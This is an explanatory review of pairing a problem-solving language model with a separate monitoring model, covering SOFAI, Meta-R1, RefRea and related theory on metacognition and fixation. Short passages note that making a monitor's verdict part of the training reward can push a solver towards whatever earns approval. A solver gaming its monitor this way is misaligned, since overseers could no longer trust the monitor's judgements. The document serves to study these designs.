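# Pairing a problem-solving model with a separate monitoring model

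## Solvers, monitors and the two levels of thinking

A solver-monitor system divides an AI's thinking between two models. The solver works on the task, while the monitor watches its progress and can warn, redirect or stop it, but doesn't do the task itself. The solver is usually a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. The design has no single inventor, and researchers have given it several names, including "metacognitive module" and "System One monitor" (after psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement). Its critics want a single model to monitor and steer its own work.

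In *SOMA*, Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a trigonometry exercise to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model that reasons at length before it answers. The task was to simplify sec x / sin x − sin x / cos x, which equals cot x. On its own, the model reached cot x and checked it several times. It then tried x = π/6, but took sec(π/6) to be 2 instead of 2/√3. The result didn't match its algebra, so the model assumed the algebra was wrong and began a long re-derivation. It wrote "Wait" 242 times before it came back to cot x, after 21,665 tokens (words or fragments of words).

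In another run, the solver's reasoning was monitored by Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability instead of prose. The solver paused every few hundred tokens, and Jev estimated the probability that the solver had already reached an answer and was re-checking it without any particular doubt. The probability was 0.03 at token 333 and 0.66 at token 717, when the system inserted a reminder that the checks might be adding nothing. The solver wrote that it was confident, but started another round of checks. At token 1,101 the probability was 0.91, and the system ended the reasoning and asked for the answer. The solver answered cot x, using 1,120 tokens in total.

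Qian and colleagues chose this case as an example of success, and each figure comes from a single run of a model whose runs vary, so the nineteenfold saving doesn't indicate the average. But models commonly keep reasoning after they reach an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, in five reasoning models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the earliest step at which a trial answer matched the final one. *APR* (2026) put the redundant share at nearly 45%, and found the same re-checking when the final answer was wrong. This happens even on very easy problems. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes a sum that Phi-4 got right in 272 tokens and the related Phi-4-reasoning got right in 4,837.

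These shares were counted in hindsight, though. Whether an answer will stand isn't known while the solver is still working, and some re-checking is useful. On another of Qian and colleagues' problems, the same solver had reached 81/625, but the correct answer is 243/625. Jev correctly judged that the solver was re-checking a finished answer without a stated concern, and the system stopped it just before the check that would have exposed the error. A monitor like this doesn't do the arithmetic, so it can be right about the solver's behaviour even when the answer is wrong.

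### Object level and meta level

The usual vocabulary for this pairing comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognitive processes into two levels. The object level is thinking about the task, and the meta level is thinking about that thinking. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level. Instructions flow back down to start, continue or end an activity, which they call control. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Control by itself brings back no information, so monitoring is needed to show whether the instructions worked.

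By design, the meta level maintains a running model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level.

Nelson and Narens's standard example is a student preparing for an examination. She decides how well she needs to know each item, studies one, judges how well she has learned it, and then either keeps studying it or moves to the next. The judgement is monitoring, and the decision to move on is control. The judgement can be badly wrong. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, and then recalled 49%. They treat introspection as an instrument whose distortions need study, like a telescope. A monitoring model's judgements about the solver call for the same caution.

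In the trigonometry run, the solver is at the object level, Jev's probabilities are the monitoring, and the reminder and the forced stop are the control. Jev only produces the probabilities, and a fixed rule turns them into actions. A monitor that also decides what work is done next is a controller. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) makes the same distinction between a monitor that observes a run and a controller that intervenes in it. The paper adds that current language models may have usable signals about their own reliability and still fail to act on them, which is monitoring without control.

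Nelson and Narens's 1990 chapter describes two levels of thinking within one person's mind. The levels must have different roles, but they don't need separate machinery. *Meta-R1* (2025) applies this scheme to two models, with the main reasoner as the object level and an additional language model as the meta level. The scheme applies equally well to a single model trained to monitor itself, so it doesn't settle whether to use one model or two.

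### Metacognition and meta-awareness

Metacognition is any thinking about thinking. *Mindful meta-awareness* (Dunne, Thompson and Schooler, 2019) divides it into knowing how minds work in general, tracking one's own mental operations, and using that tracking to adjust what one does. Meta-awareness is the narrower ability to notice explicitly what one's mind is doing at the moment, as when a reader realises that her mind has wandered while her eyes kept moving down the page.

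A person can know a lot about how thinking works and still often fail to notice what their own mind is doing. The reader knew that nobody takes in a text while daydreaming, but didn't notice the daydreaming. Likewise, a solver that would write, if asked, that repeated checks waste effort may be rechecking its work and writing "Wait" for the two-hundredth time. Much monitoring also happens without awareness. *Meta-Awareness* (Chin and Schooler, 2009) gives the example of a speaker who tacitly adjusts her volume to the noise in a room, a process that fails once she puts on headphones.

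In laboratory studies of mind-wandering, either people press a button when they notice that their minds have wandered, or an experimenter interrupts them at intervals to ask. Chin and Schooler report that the episodes caught by interruption are associated with larger losses in comprehension and memory, which suggests that the more harmful lapses are the ones people don't notice on their own. A monitor that checks the solver every few hundred tokens resembles the experimenter's interruptions, except that the person in the laboratory still reports on herself, whereas Jev answers in the solver's place.

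Dunne and colleagues distinguish two kinds of meta-awareness. The widely accepted kind is intermittent and takes the form of a verbal judgement ("I am not paying attention"). Drawing on a Tibetan style of meditation, they propose a sustained kind that involves no such judgement, and compare it to watching a film while staying aware of sitting in a cinema. Jev's periodic verdict on a written statement is closer to the intermittent kind. The sustained kind seems harder for a separate monitor to supply, and it is closer to what supporters of built-in metacognition have in mind. Human meta-awareness is a form of conscious experience, but the term refers only to a function when applied to AI systems. The choice between a separate monitor and built-in metacognition does not depend on whether language models experience anything.

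*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found that "metacognition" has no agreed definition for language models and that many papers apply the word to any step in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. A result published as metacognition may therefore concern a model rereading its own draft, and have no bearing on the use of a second model.

### What counts as a solver-monitor pair

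In a solver-monitor pair, the solver is responsible for producing the answer, and the monitor is responsible for judging the solver's progress. The monitor's judgement must also be able to change the work while it is under way. Several familiar arrangements lack one of these features.

In a debate, two models argue for rival answers and attack each other's arguments, but neither is at a higher level than the other. Nelson and Narens sketched this symmetric case in 1990, using the example of two department chairmen discussing their respective departments.

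A router reads the question and picks a model to handle it before any work starts. It sends that model an instruction and gets nothing back. Qian and colleagues observe that people had mostly used fast decision models like Jev this way, as gates that play no part once the reasoning begins.

A grader scores the finished answer. It resembles the "spylike" observer in Nelson and Narens's diagram, which has information about a system but no control over it. The grader's score may lead someone to discard the answer or retrain the solver, but it comes too late to change the run that produced the answer.

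The distinction between a grader and a monitor is less clear for agents, which are language models that take many actions in a row, such as searching the web or running code. A grader that scores every step and sends the bad ones back is effectively a monitor. A monitor can also have several parts. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (2026) puts two in a search agent's loop, a fast one that looks for inconsistencies and a slow one that draws on patterns from earlier runs. Both supervise the same solver, so the system still has two roles, solver and monitor.

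The same model can act as both solver and monitor in separate sessions. The monitoring session starts with a fresh context, which contains the work to be judged but not the history that produced it. Because the two sessions share the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, they probably share many blind spots. A different model may not have the solver's blind spots, but it may be weaker or misread what the solver is doing. If a fresh session of the same model catches an error, that supports separating the contexts but gives no reason to use a second model.

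### Some mechanics of language models

The reasoning trace is the text that the solver writes on its way to an answer. A monitor that reads only the trace has no access to anything the solver computes without writing down. The monitor is also limited by its context window, the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Qian and colleagues gave Jev at most 2,048 tokens, keeping the question whole and dropping the oldest reasoning when space ran out. With that limit, a monitor reads roughly the last tenth of a 20,000-token trace. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the code around a model its harness. In a solver-monitor system, the harness is ordinary software that pauses the solver, passes the trace to the monitor and inserts any reminder.

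A model can process a block of supplied tokens in parallel, but it writes its own tokens one at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each. A monitor that reads a long trace and returns one number can therefore take far less time to run than a solver that writes pages of text, unless it has to reread the whole trace every time the solver pauses.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The phrase "optimisation loop" can therefore refer either to a solver's pursuit of the goal of its current task or to the training that shapes the solver through reward. A monitor can be outside the first loop but inside the second. If developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, every round of training pushes the solver towards whatever earns a good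 verdict.

AUROC measures how well a monitor's scores separate good work from bad. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".) It is the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(score of good > score of bad) + ½ P(score of good = score of bad)

Suppose a monitor gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The measure depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor that gave every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 would reach 1.0, but its scores would be useless as probabilities, and a stopping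 rule set at 0.4 or 0.6 would treat all the answers alike. Liu and colleagues distinguish sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from calibration, which is how well it matches the actual success rate.

### The two positions

Supporters of a separate monitor argue that a model working towards a goal stops keeping track of how the work is going, and that a second model outside the optimisation loop can do this instead. Supporters of built-in metacognition argue that the solver should do its own monitoring and control, because it has the most direct access to its own state and can act at once on what it finds. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) argue for a version of the built-in view in which self-monitoring is part of a system's own model of the world, because they expect outside constraints to become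 brittle as systems grow more capable. They are concerned more with values and safety than with wasted tokens.

The two camps disagree about whether an outside monitor detects errors that the solver misses, and about how reliable the monitor's judgement is once the solver is under pressure to satisfy it. They also disagree about whether the monitor's interventions improve the result, and whether any improvement is worth the cost of a second model when the same money could buy the solver more time to think.

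## The case for giving monitoring to a second model

The engineering case for a second model is the ordinary case for building software out of parts. A part that does one job and has a clear boundary is easier to choose, replace and test. This argument could hold even if solvers don't lose perspective as they work.

Much of the case comes from work on SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), an architecture from IBM and several universities. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, described a system in which a fast solver answers every problem first, from past experience, and reports its confidence. A metacognitive agent then either accepts the answer or calls a slow solver, which reasons the problem through. The agent starts with a quick check of whether the confidence is high enough for what is at stake. If it isn't, and time allows, the agent compares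 the two solvers more carefully and calls the slow one only if

expected reward of the slow solver − expected reward of the fast answer > cost of running the slow solver

The agent estimates these quantities partly from records of each solver's past performance on the same task. Because it decides what work happens next, it is a controller as well as a monitor.

### The engineering arguments

Solving and judging may call for different strengths. *Meta-R1* attributes much of the wasted and mistaken work in reasoning models to their writing one token after another, which it says interferes with self-monitoring. It gives the monitoring to a small instruction-following model, on the grounds that such models reply quickly and briefly. *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (2026) divides the work among three agents, a Reasoner, a Monitor and a Controller. It argues that when one model revises its own draft,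 the criticism and the correction are mixed in a single stream of text, so it is hard to tell which remark fixed which mistake. Separate roles leave a record of what failed and what fixed it that the system can use on later problems. But the three agents differ in their prompts, and one set of weights could run all three, so this argument supports separate roles more than separate models.

Francesca Rossi, IBM's global lead for AI ethics and one of SOFAI's designers, argues for a separate monitor because it makes the system modular. "The beauty of keeping metacognition separate is that it puts alignment within reach," she says in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an article by Brodsky for IBM's website. In her scheme, evaluators sit between the model and the user. They check each answer against a company policy, an ethical standard or a rule for the task, and send it back for revision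 if it falls short. Different countries or departments can have different evaluators. When a rule changes, engineers update the evaluator without changing the solver. They can also audit the system by tracing which solver produced an answer, then adjust the monitor's settings.

Rossi has a stake in the design, and the article gives no measurements for these uses. The published tests of SOFAI involve grids, plans, graph colourings and code, for which a right answer is much easier to define than for an ethical standard.

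Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, also keep the monitor separate because they want to add and remove solvers over time. If the solvers did their own metacognition, each would need to know which others were available, and all of them would need updating whenever one was added. With a central agent, only that agent's list of solvers has to change. This argument is weaker for a system with one solver.

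The SOFAI grid-navigation experiment shows how engineers can recalibrate a monitor without retraining a solver. SOFAI had to cross a grid without knowing where the goal was or which moves carried penalties. After every 25 journeys, the metacognitive agent reviewed a recent sample of them. In each journey, it found the fast solver's first move and replayed the rest with the slow solver alone. If the replay scored better, the agent then used the slow solver more often. Over 500 journeys on each of ten grids, SOFAI's average penalty was 156, against 208 for the slow solver alone and 622 for the fast one. It took less than half as long as the slow solver. The paper claims that SOFAI did better on every criterion, but according to its own figures, the fast solver finished sooner and the slow solver found shorter routes.

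A monitor can also work from less text than the solver needs. *Meta-R1*'s monitor receives a few paragraphs at a time, which is one reason that a very small model can do the job. (A short context may also spare the monitor the solver's assumptions, but that belongs to the argument about perspective.)

Finally, a separate monitor has to express its judgement in a form another component can read, such as a score or advice. Engineers can log these judgements and compare them with the actual outcomes. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, turn two psychological theories of metacognition into algorithms with explicit monitoring steps. They argue that naming these steps gives engineers terms for describing which component failed. For example, engineers could say whether a system misjudged a problem's difficulty or chose the wrong strategy. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that they offer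 no experiments.

But a single model can also give explicit signals. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the model scores its "feeling of knowing" before it starts. After answering, it fills in a required field with its confidence that the answer is correct, from 0 to 1. An engineer can test those numbers in the same way as a separate monitor's. The advantage of a separate monitor is that an engineer can change how it scores the work without risking a change in how the solver does it.

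### SOFAI-LM

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) adapts SOFAI to language models. Earlier versions of SOFAI chose between the fast solver and the slow one. SOFAI-LM first gives the fast solver several attempts, with feedback after each.

One of their two tasks was graph colouring. The solver must give every point in a network one of a fixed number of colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The metacognitive module scores a proposed colouring y as

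C(y) = lines whose ends have different colours / all lines

The paper's worked example is a network with ten points and twelve lines, which the solver must colour using at most four colours. The fast model's first attempt gave the same colour to points h, i and j, which are all joined to one another. The module listed these clashes and added a solved version of the three-point problem as a hint. In one continuation, the second attempt fixed the clashes but gave a and c the same colour, for a score of 11/12. Only a score of 1 counts as a solution and the example allows two attempts, so the module then handed the problem to the slow model. The experiments allowed the fast model up to 15 attempts, and the module could call the slow model earlier if the score stopped improving.

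The other task was to repair short programs from DebugBench, a collection in which each program contains a planted bug. The module sent the repaired code to LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, which ran it against hidden tests. If the code failed, the site returned a failing test and the expected output.

In the main comparison, the fast model was Granite 3.3 8B with its thinking mode off, and the slow model was DeepSeek R1 8B. On solvable graphs with 25 points, SOFAI-LM succeeded on 42% and the slow model alone on 2%. Their success rates were 70% and 37% on the Python programs, and 73% and 40% on the C++ programs. The paper reports SOFAI-LM was also faster, although an earlier passage describes the slow model as quicker on average.

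The slow model can account for at most about two of the 42 points in the colouring result, and the rest came from the fast model and its feedback. The best results came when the module passed the slow model the problem alone, without the earlier attempts. The experimenters had turned off random sampling, so this call should repeat the slow model's standalone run, which succeeded on 2% of the graphs.

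That feedback came from a program, not from a model's judgement. The "metacognitive module" compares colours line by line or sends code to be run. It can't be wrong about whether a colouring is valid, and it applies the same standard that decides the final score. The fast model had up to 15 attempts, each followed by an exact report of what was wrong, while the slow model had one attempt and no report. A fairer test would have put the slow model in the same loop.

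Khandelwal and colleagues also ran Granite in both roles, with its thinking mode on in the slow role. The combined system still did much better than Granite thinking alone. They credit the architecture, but access to a perfect checker would explain the result just as well. The experiments make a good case that, for small models on problems a program can check, exact feedback helps more than longer reasoning. They are much weaker evidence for using a language model as the monitor, because it may approve a wrong colouring, or report errors in a correct one and cause the solver to spoil it. Khandelwal and colleagues also acknowledge that each new kind of problem needs its own evaluator. Nobody can write an exact one for a legal argument or a medical diagnosis.

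The planning experiments by Fabiano and colleagues have the same limitation, since their monitor is a validator that simulates a plan and counts the goals it meets. The benefit also depended on which solvers were used. Combining a fast language-model planner with a conventional planner called Fast Downward raised the share of problems solved from 76% for Fast Downward alone to 84%, and halved the average time. Another conventional planner, LPG, solved every problem by itself in 0.66 seconds on average. Adding the fast planner and the monitor to LPG raised the time to 2.44 seconds, but also raised the share of shortest possible plans from 46% to 76%.

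### Meta-R1

*Meta-R1* is a more relevant test because its monitor is a language model. The solvers were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The monitors were much smaller Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5 billion parameters in the standard version and 3 billion in the "Pro" version.

Before the solver starts, the monitor restates the problem as a list of knowns, goals and constraints, and rates it easy, medium or difficult. The rating determines how much the solver may write and which of three reasoning styles it uses, from full step-by-step reasoning to almost none.

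While the solver works, the system divides its trace into chunks of five paragraphs and counts certain words and symbols. Some, such as "let", "therefore" and "=", may point to factual errors, and others, such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", may point to errors of method. If either kind is frequent enough, the system sends the chunk to the monitor along with the suspected type of error. It also sends a chunk if several have gone unchecked. For a suspected factual error, the monitor looks for contradictions, broken constraints, misapplied theorems and slips in calculation. For an error of method, it looks for loops, stalled progress and too much switching between approaches. If it finds a problem, it writes advice, which the system forces into the solver's trace one token at a time. The solver already has instructions to act on such advice if it appears.

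The word count is a crude filter. The published thresholds are 6 factual words and 3 method words per thousand tokens. In a chunk of 300 tokens, two equals signs exceed the first threshold and a single "but" exceeds the second, so on mathematics the monitor must be reading most of what the solver writes. Read literally, the published rule also checks for factual errors first and never checks a chunk for loops if it exceeds the factual threshold.

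In the last stage, the system stops the solver once it has used up its allowance (40 chunks for a difficult problem, 30 for a medium one). The system inserts a sentence saying that the solver has finished thinking, and the solver must then answer. Jev judged the trigonometry run from what the solver had written, whereas *Meta-R1*'s monitor sets the limit before the solver has written anything.

The tests used three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 much harder ones). With the 14-billion-parameter solver, average accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.7% in the standard version and 87.0% in the Pro version, while average token use fell from 5,691 to 3,831 and 3,941, respectively. With the larger solver, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.2% and 89.5%, and token use fell from 4,588 to 3,302 and 3,478. Average token use therefore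 fell by 24–33%, which doesn't match the abstract's claim that it fell "to" 15.7–32.7% of the original.

The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 27.3% over rival methods. This seems to be the relative difference between 70.0% and 55.0% on AIME 2024. The method that scored 55.0% did worse there than the unmodified solver. The best single-model rivals were much closer. S-GRPO, which trains the solver to stop earlier, averaged 84.7% with the smaller solver and needed only 3,194 tokens. On the larger solver, Soft Thinking reached 89.2% with 3,593 tokens, almost level with the Pro version.

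To find out what each stage contributed, the experimenters removed them one at a time from the standard version with the 14-billion solver.

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 94.2% | 2,129 | 93.5% | 3,844 |
| Full *Meta-R1* | 95.9% | 691 | 94.5% | 2,903 |
| Without planning | 95.7% | 983 | 94.2% | 3,307 |
| Without checks during the work | 94.5% | 650 | 93.8% | 2,770 |
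| Without the stopping rule | 95.8% | 971 | 94.4% | 3,096 |

The checks made while the solver works account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the gain is small. On MATH500 it is 0.7 points, or three or four problems. The checks also add a few tokens. The token savings come from the planning and the stopping rule. Both depend on a judgement made before the solver has written anything, so in that respect they are more like routing than monitoring.

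Larger monitors barely helped. With the smaller solver, moving from a 3-billion-parameter monitor to a 7-billion one brought no improvement, and a 14-billion one added 0.1 points. The paper concludes that small models are good enough for the job, and they may be. But much of the benefit may come from interrupting the solver, with the content of the advice mattering less. The ablations can't separate these explanations because they remove whole stages and never replace the monitor's advice with a stock reminder.

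### An agent with a reference model

*RefRea* (Mai, Yin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) supervises an agent by comparing it with a more cautious version of itself. The agent works in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks, such as finding an animal and putting it in a particular box. The system periodically writes notes on how the work is going. Notes that are followed by a reward become "validated", and the others remain exploratory.

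The reasoning model, which takes the actions, receives both exploratory and validated notes, while the reference model receives only the validated ones. Each model proposes the next action, and a small text-comparison model scores how similar the proposals are. If the score is below 0.8, the system discards the newest exploratory note and has the reasoning model propose another action, up to five tries.

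Across 30 task types with Qwen2-72B, the system averaged 51.95 points, against 42.87 for Reflexion, in which a single model reflects on its own failures. On a subset of three tasks, removing the reference model lowered the score from 58.11 to 50.33. The main experiments used the same language model for both roles, so the roles differed only in the notes they could see. These results support separating contexts, but don't show that using a different model would help. In a small test that mixed models, giving the acting role to the stronger Qwen3-32B added 10 to 13 points, while giving it the reference role added 3 to 6.

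The reference model is also an unusual monitor because it proposes its own action and never evaluates the other model's work. The system therefore has to treat disagreement as a sign of error. This will hold back good new ideas that the validated notes don't yet suggest, and it will miss any mistake that both paths make. Comparing wording can also hide differences in action, since two instructions that differ only in which box to use may score as nearly identical.

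### What has followed

The solvers in SOFAI-LM, *Meta-R1* and *RefRea* were open language models from 2024 and 2025 with between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems. A stronger solver makes fewer mistakes that a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor could catch, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be harder for such a monitor to recognise. Later papers still use the designs, however. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) applies SOFAI's fast solver, slow solver and central controller to motion planning. It also describes how solutions that the slow solver has produced or checked can train the fast one, so that the system needs the slow solver less over time. The system in *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* keeps the separate monitor and controller, and is meant to learn from the record they leave.

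The survey by Liu and colleagues lists *Meta-R1* alongside systems that instead put similar functions inside one model. Pangu Embedded trains a single model to reason in both a fast and a slow mode, and SAGE-nano adds metacognitive components to the network itself.

### The limited channel

The main objection to all these designs is that a monitor can judge only the information it receives. In the original SOFAI, the fast solver passes on a proposed answer and a confidence value. SOFAI-LM's module receives a finished answer. *Meta-R1*'s monitor receives five paragraphs and a suspected type of error, and the comparison in *RefRea* uses two short descriptions of an action.

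The monitor misses some problems because it sees only part of the solver's text. *Meta-R1*'s monitor looks for contradictions within a chunk, so it won't detect a contradiction with a result from forty paragraphs earlier. It is also supposed to detect loops, but a loop longer than five paragraphs will look like new work. In the trigonometry example, a monitor that saw only the long re-derivation could not have detected that the solver had already found cot x. A longer context would fix this but would make the monitor bigger or slower.

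A longer context can't show the monitor what the solver never wrote down. The solver's internal states may hold signs of doubt that don't appear in its words, and the solver itself might be able to use them. Supporters of built-in metacognition emphasize this point.

One reply is that a meta level is not meant to see everything. In Nelson and Narens's theory, which Oh and Gobet formalise, the meta level works from a model of the object level, and a model leaves things out. The channel only needs to carry enough information for the decision at hand. A finished graph colouring clearly contains everything needed to judge it. Recent text and a brief history may be enough to tell whether a solver is repeating itself. It is less clear that text can show whether the solver has any real basis for a step it states confidently.

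Giving a model more information doesn't always help. When SOFAI-LM called its slow model, Khandelwal and colleagues tried giving it the problem alone, the problem with the best attempt so far, or the full history of attempts and feedback. The problem alone worked best for graph colouring, but the extra material helped with debugging. They conjecture that this is because a bug is local, so failed repairs narrow the search, while a bad colouring may need to be redone from scratch. The experiment tested what to show a solver, not a monitor, but it suggests that the right amount of information to pass between models depends on the task.

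Engineers could give the monitor more information by letting it read the solver's internal states as well as its text, but that would weaken the argument from modularity. A monitor that reads only text can be moved from one solver to the next because text is a common format. A monitor fitted to one model's internal states would probably need refitting whenever the solver changed.

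## Why a monitor outside the optimisation loop might keep perspective

Modularity would be a reason for a separate monitor even if solvers judged their own work perfectly. The argument from perspective is that they don't, because pursuing a goal gets in the way. It has four steps:

1. Pursuing a goal narrows what the solver attends to.
2. The narrowing also distorts the solver's judgement of its own progress.
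3. A monitor that doesn't pursue the goal doesn't undergo this narrowing.
4. The monitor can therefore notice problems that the solver can't.

The claim about distorted judgement matters most for the choice between one model and two. If the narrowing affected only the work, the solver could still tell that it was stuck and try something else. The trigonometry run seems to show both kinds of trouble, since the solver blamed its algebra for an error it had made while checking and kept treating cot x as unsettled. But one run can't show that pursuit of the goal caused either mistake. The cause may be that the model learned from examples full of re-checking.

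The argument also holds only if the monitor has enough information and skill to recognise a problem. A passer-by has no stake in a surgical operation but would miss most of what went wrong. But the conclusion is stronger than it needs to be, because a monitor would be useful even if it only detected problems that the solver could detect but usually misses.

### Three meanings of "outside"

A monitor can be outside the solver's context, task or training reward. Each kind of separation would protect the monitor from a different source of error, so each leads to different predictions.

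A monitor that starts with a fresh context has no early guess to anchor on. If the solver's history misleads it, a fresh session of the same model should catch roughly as many errors as a different model of equal ability. The benefit should also shrink as engineers show the monitor more of the solver's trace.

A monitor outside the task has no stake in finishing it. For a language model, a stake can be just an instruction to produce an answer and earlier text that already works towards one, whether or not the model wants anything. If that stake is what makes the solver lose perspective, a change of role should help even when the monitor reads the whole history. The benefit should be largest late in a long run, when the solver has written the most text following its approach.

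A monitor is outside the training reward if it wasn't shaped by the incentives that shaped the solver. Suppose training rewarded a model for sounding confident. Every session of that model will tend to write confidently and may also rate confident writing highly, so a fresh context or a new instruction won't fix the problem. In this case, only a separately trained monitor is likely to flag it.

Most real arrangements are outside in one sense and inside in another.

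| Monitor | Outside the context? | Outside the task? | Outside the training reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh session of the solver, told only to judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| The solver, told halfway through to stop and judge its work | No | Partly | No |
| Another company's model, given the full trace and told to finish the job | No | No | Yes |
| Jev in the trigonometry run | Partly, since it reads recent reasoning | Yes | Probably |
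| The reference model in *RefRea* | Partly, since it sees only validated notes | No, since it proposes its own actions | No |

An experiment that compares a solver with a different model in a fresh session changes all three at once. If the second model does better, the result can't show which change was responsible.

### Minsky's B-brain

The best-known early version of the idea is in *The Society of Mind* (1986), by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In a chapter called *B-Brains*, he imagines a brain with two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain's inputs and outputs connect only to the A-brain. Minsky suggests several things that B might learn to recognise and simple ways it could respond. If A is repeating itself, B makes it stop and do something else. If A is lost in detail, B makes it take a higher-level view, and if A is being too vague, B makes it focus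 on details.

B can do this without understanding what A's activities mean or what A is trying to achieve. Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess how a client thinks without knowing every detail of the client's profession. B can detect a loop in A's behaviour whatever the subject matter.

B notices the loop because it looks only at A's activity, while A is occupied with the world. Unlike the argument about narrowing, Minsky's argument doesn't depend on goals distorting A's judgement, so it is more modest and easier to defend. But it covers only problems that show up in the form of the work, such as repetition and drift, and not errors like a wrong value for sec(π/6), which has the same form as a right one.

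Minsky also gives the main objection, which is that when A is adding up a long column of numbers, B may mistake the repetition for a loop and interfere. Much the same happened in Qian and colleagues' 81/625 case, when the system cut off a useful check. More training might teach B that sums are repetitive, but B would then be learning about A's task and would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

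Minsky's design also does not make the B-brain fully independent of the A-brain it monitors. Both are parts of one mind, so the chapter supports separating the two roles but has little bearing on whether to use two models. He also lets B supervise how A learns, for example by making A remember something that B judges good. B would then help set A's training reward, and A might learn to do whatever B approves of. Minsky warns that the system could become unstable if A and B watch each other too closely. He sees no reason to stop at two levels, since a C-brain could watch B, but C would have the same limits as B.

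### Contemplative AI

Laukkonen and colleagues, who want to build ideas from Buddhist contemplative practice into AI systems, come closer to the claim that narrowing distorts judgement. They worry that narrow goals can "capture" a system's processing, so that it no longer considers alternatives that might be better. They give the example of a climber so intent on the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber and tells himself that the mission requires it. His goal affects both what he responds to and how he justifies his actions.

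Their remedy, however, is mostly a layer inside the same system. They adapt a model from active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce its prediction errors. The model has three levels, for perception, attention and meta-awareness. The part that links each level's state *s* to its observations *o* is

p(o₁ | s₁, γ₁) × p(o₂ | s₂, γ₂) × p(o₃ | s₃)

Each γ is a precision, the confidence the system gives to observations at that level. The attention level adjusts γ₁, and the meta-awareness level adjusts γ₂. For a reader whose mind has wandered, the first level concerns the words on the page, the second whether attention is on them, and the third whether she has noticed where her attention is. When the third level detects the lapse, it can change how the second directs attention, so that she takes in the words again.

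The third level has no γ of its own, because no level above adjusts it. All three levels belong to one generative model and serve the same overall aim of reducing prediction error. If pursuing a goal distorts a system's view of itself, it could distort the meta-awareness level too. Laukkonen and colleagues answer that mindful monitoring isn't tied to any particular goal and attends to everything the system is doing. That describes what the level should be like, but the equations don't guarantee it.

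The experiment doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-4o scored higher on AILuminate, a benchmark of how well models resist requests for dangerous material, when prompts asked it to reflect on contemplative principles. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model detects that it has become fixated on a narrow goal.

One of their other proposals does include a separate classifier that compares each output with a written charter and blocks or revises any that violate it. But the classifier inspects outputs and doesn't monitor the system for capture while it works. Their paper therefore supports the worry about goals more than it supports a second model as the solution.

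### Fixation in control rooms and operating theatres

The idea that an outsider keeps perspective comes largely from experience with people. David Woods, who studied how operators handle simulated nuclear-plant emergencies, reviewed much of the evidence with colleagues in *Behind Human Error* (1994). They describe a failure called fixation, in which people stick to a diagnosis or plan despite having chances to revise it. The first diagnosis is usually reasonable given the early evidence, but people don't update it when the situation changes. According to the book, the teams at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl seem to have behaved this way.

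Fixation can take several forms. Some operators jump between many explanations without ever considering the right one, and others explain away every sign that something is wrong. A third group sticks to a single strategy, repeating an action or re-checking the same readings, which is the form that looks most like an overthinking language model. People in this group often notice that they are getting nowhere and carry on anyway. The claim about distorted judgement is wrong in these cases, because they judge their progress accurately but don't act on it. Another warning would tell them what they already know, so they may need somebody with the authority to stop them.

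According to the review, breaking a fixation usually takes a person with a fresh point of view, which it defines as one unbiased by the immediate context. This suggests that being outside the solver's context helps. It doesn't show whether having less at stake also helps, since a colleague who walks into a control room during an emergency wants to save the plant as much as anyone there.

The claim rests on studies of people who revised, or failed to revise, wrong diagnoses. These studies can't show how often a newcomer talks a team out of a correct diagnosis, and a monitor will make that mistake as well as catch errors. The review also warns of hindsight bias, since it is easy to decide that a cue should have alerted the team once everyone knows the answer.

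Woods and colleagues suggest that a team can get a fresh view by bringing in someone with a different background, having some members form their opinions separately, or appointing a member to criticise the others. But they also suggest giving the original operators better displays, because poor feedback about the plant often contributes to fixation. That remedy needs no second person and resembles the exact error reports that SOFAI-LM gave its solver.

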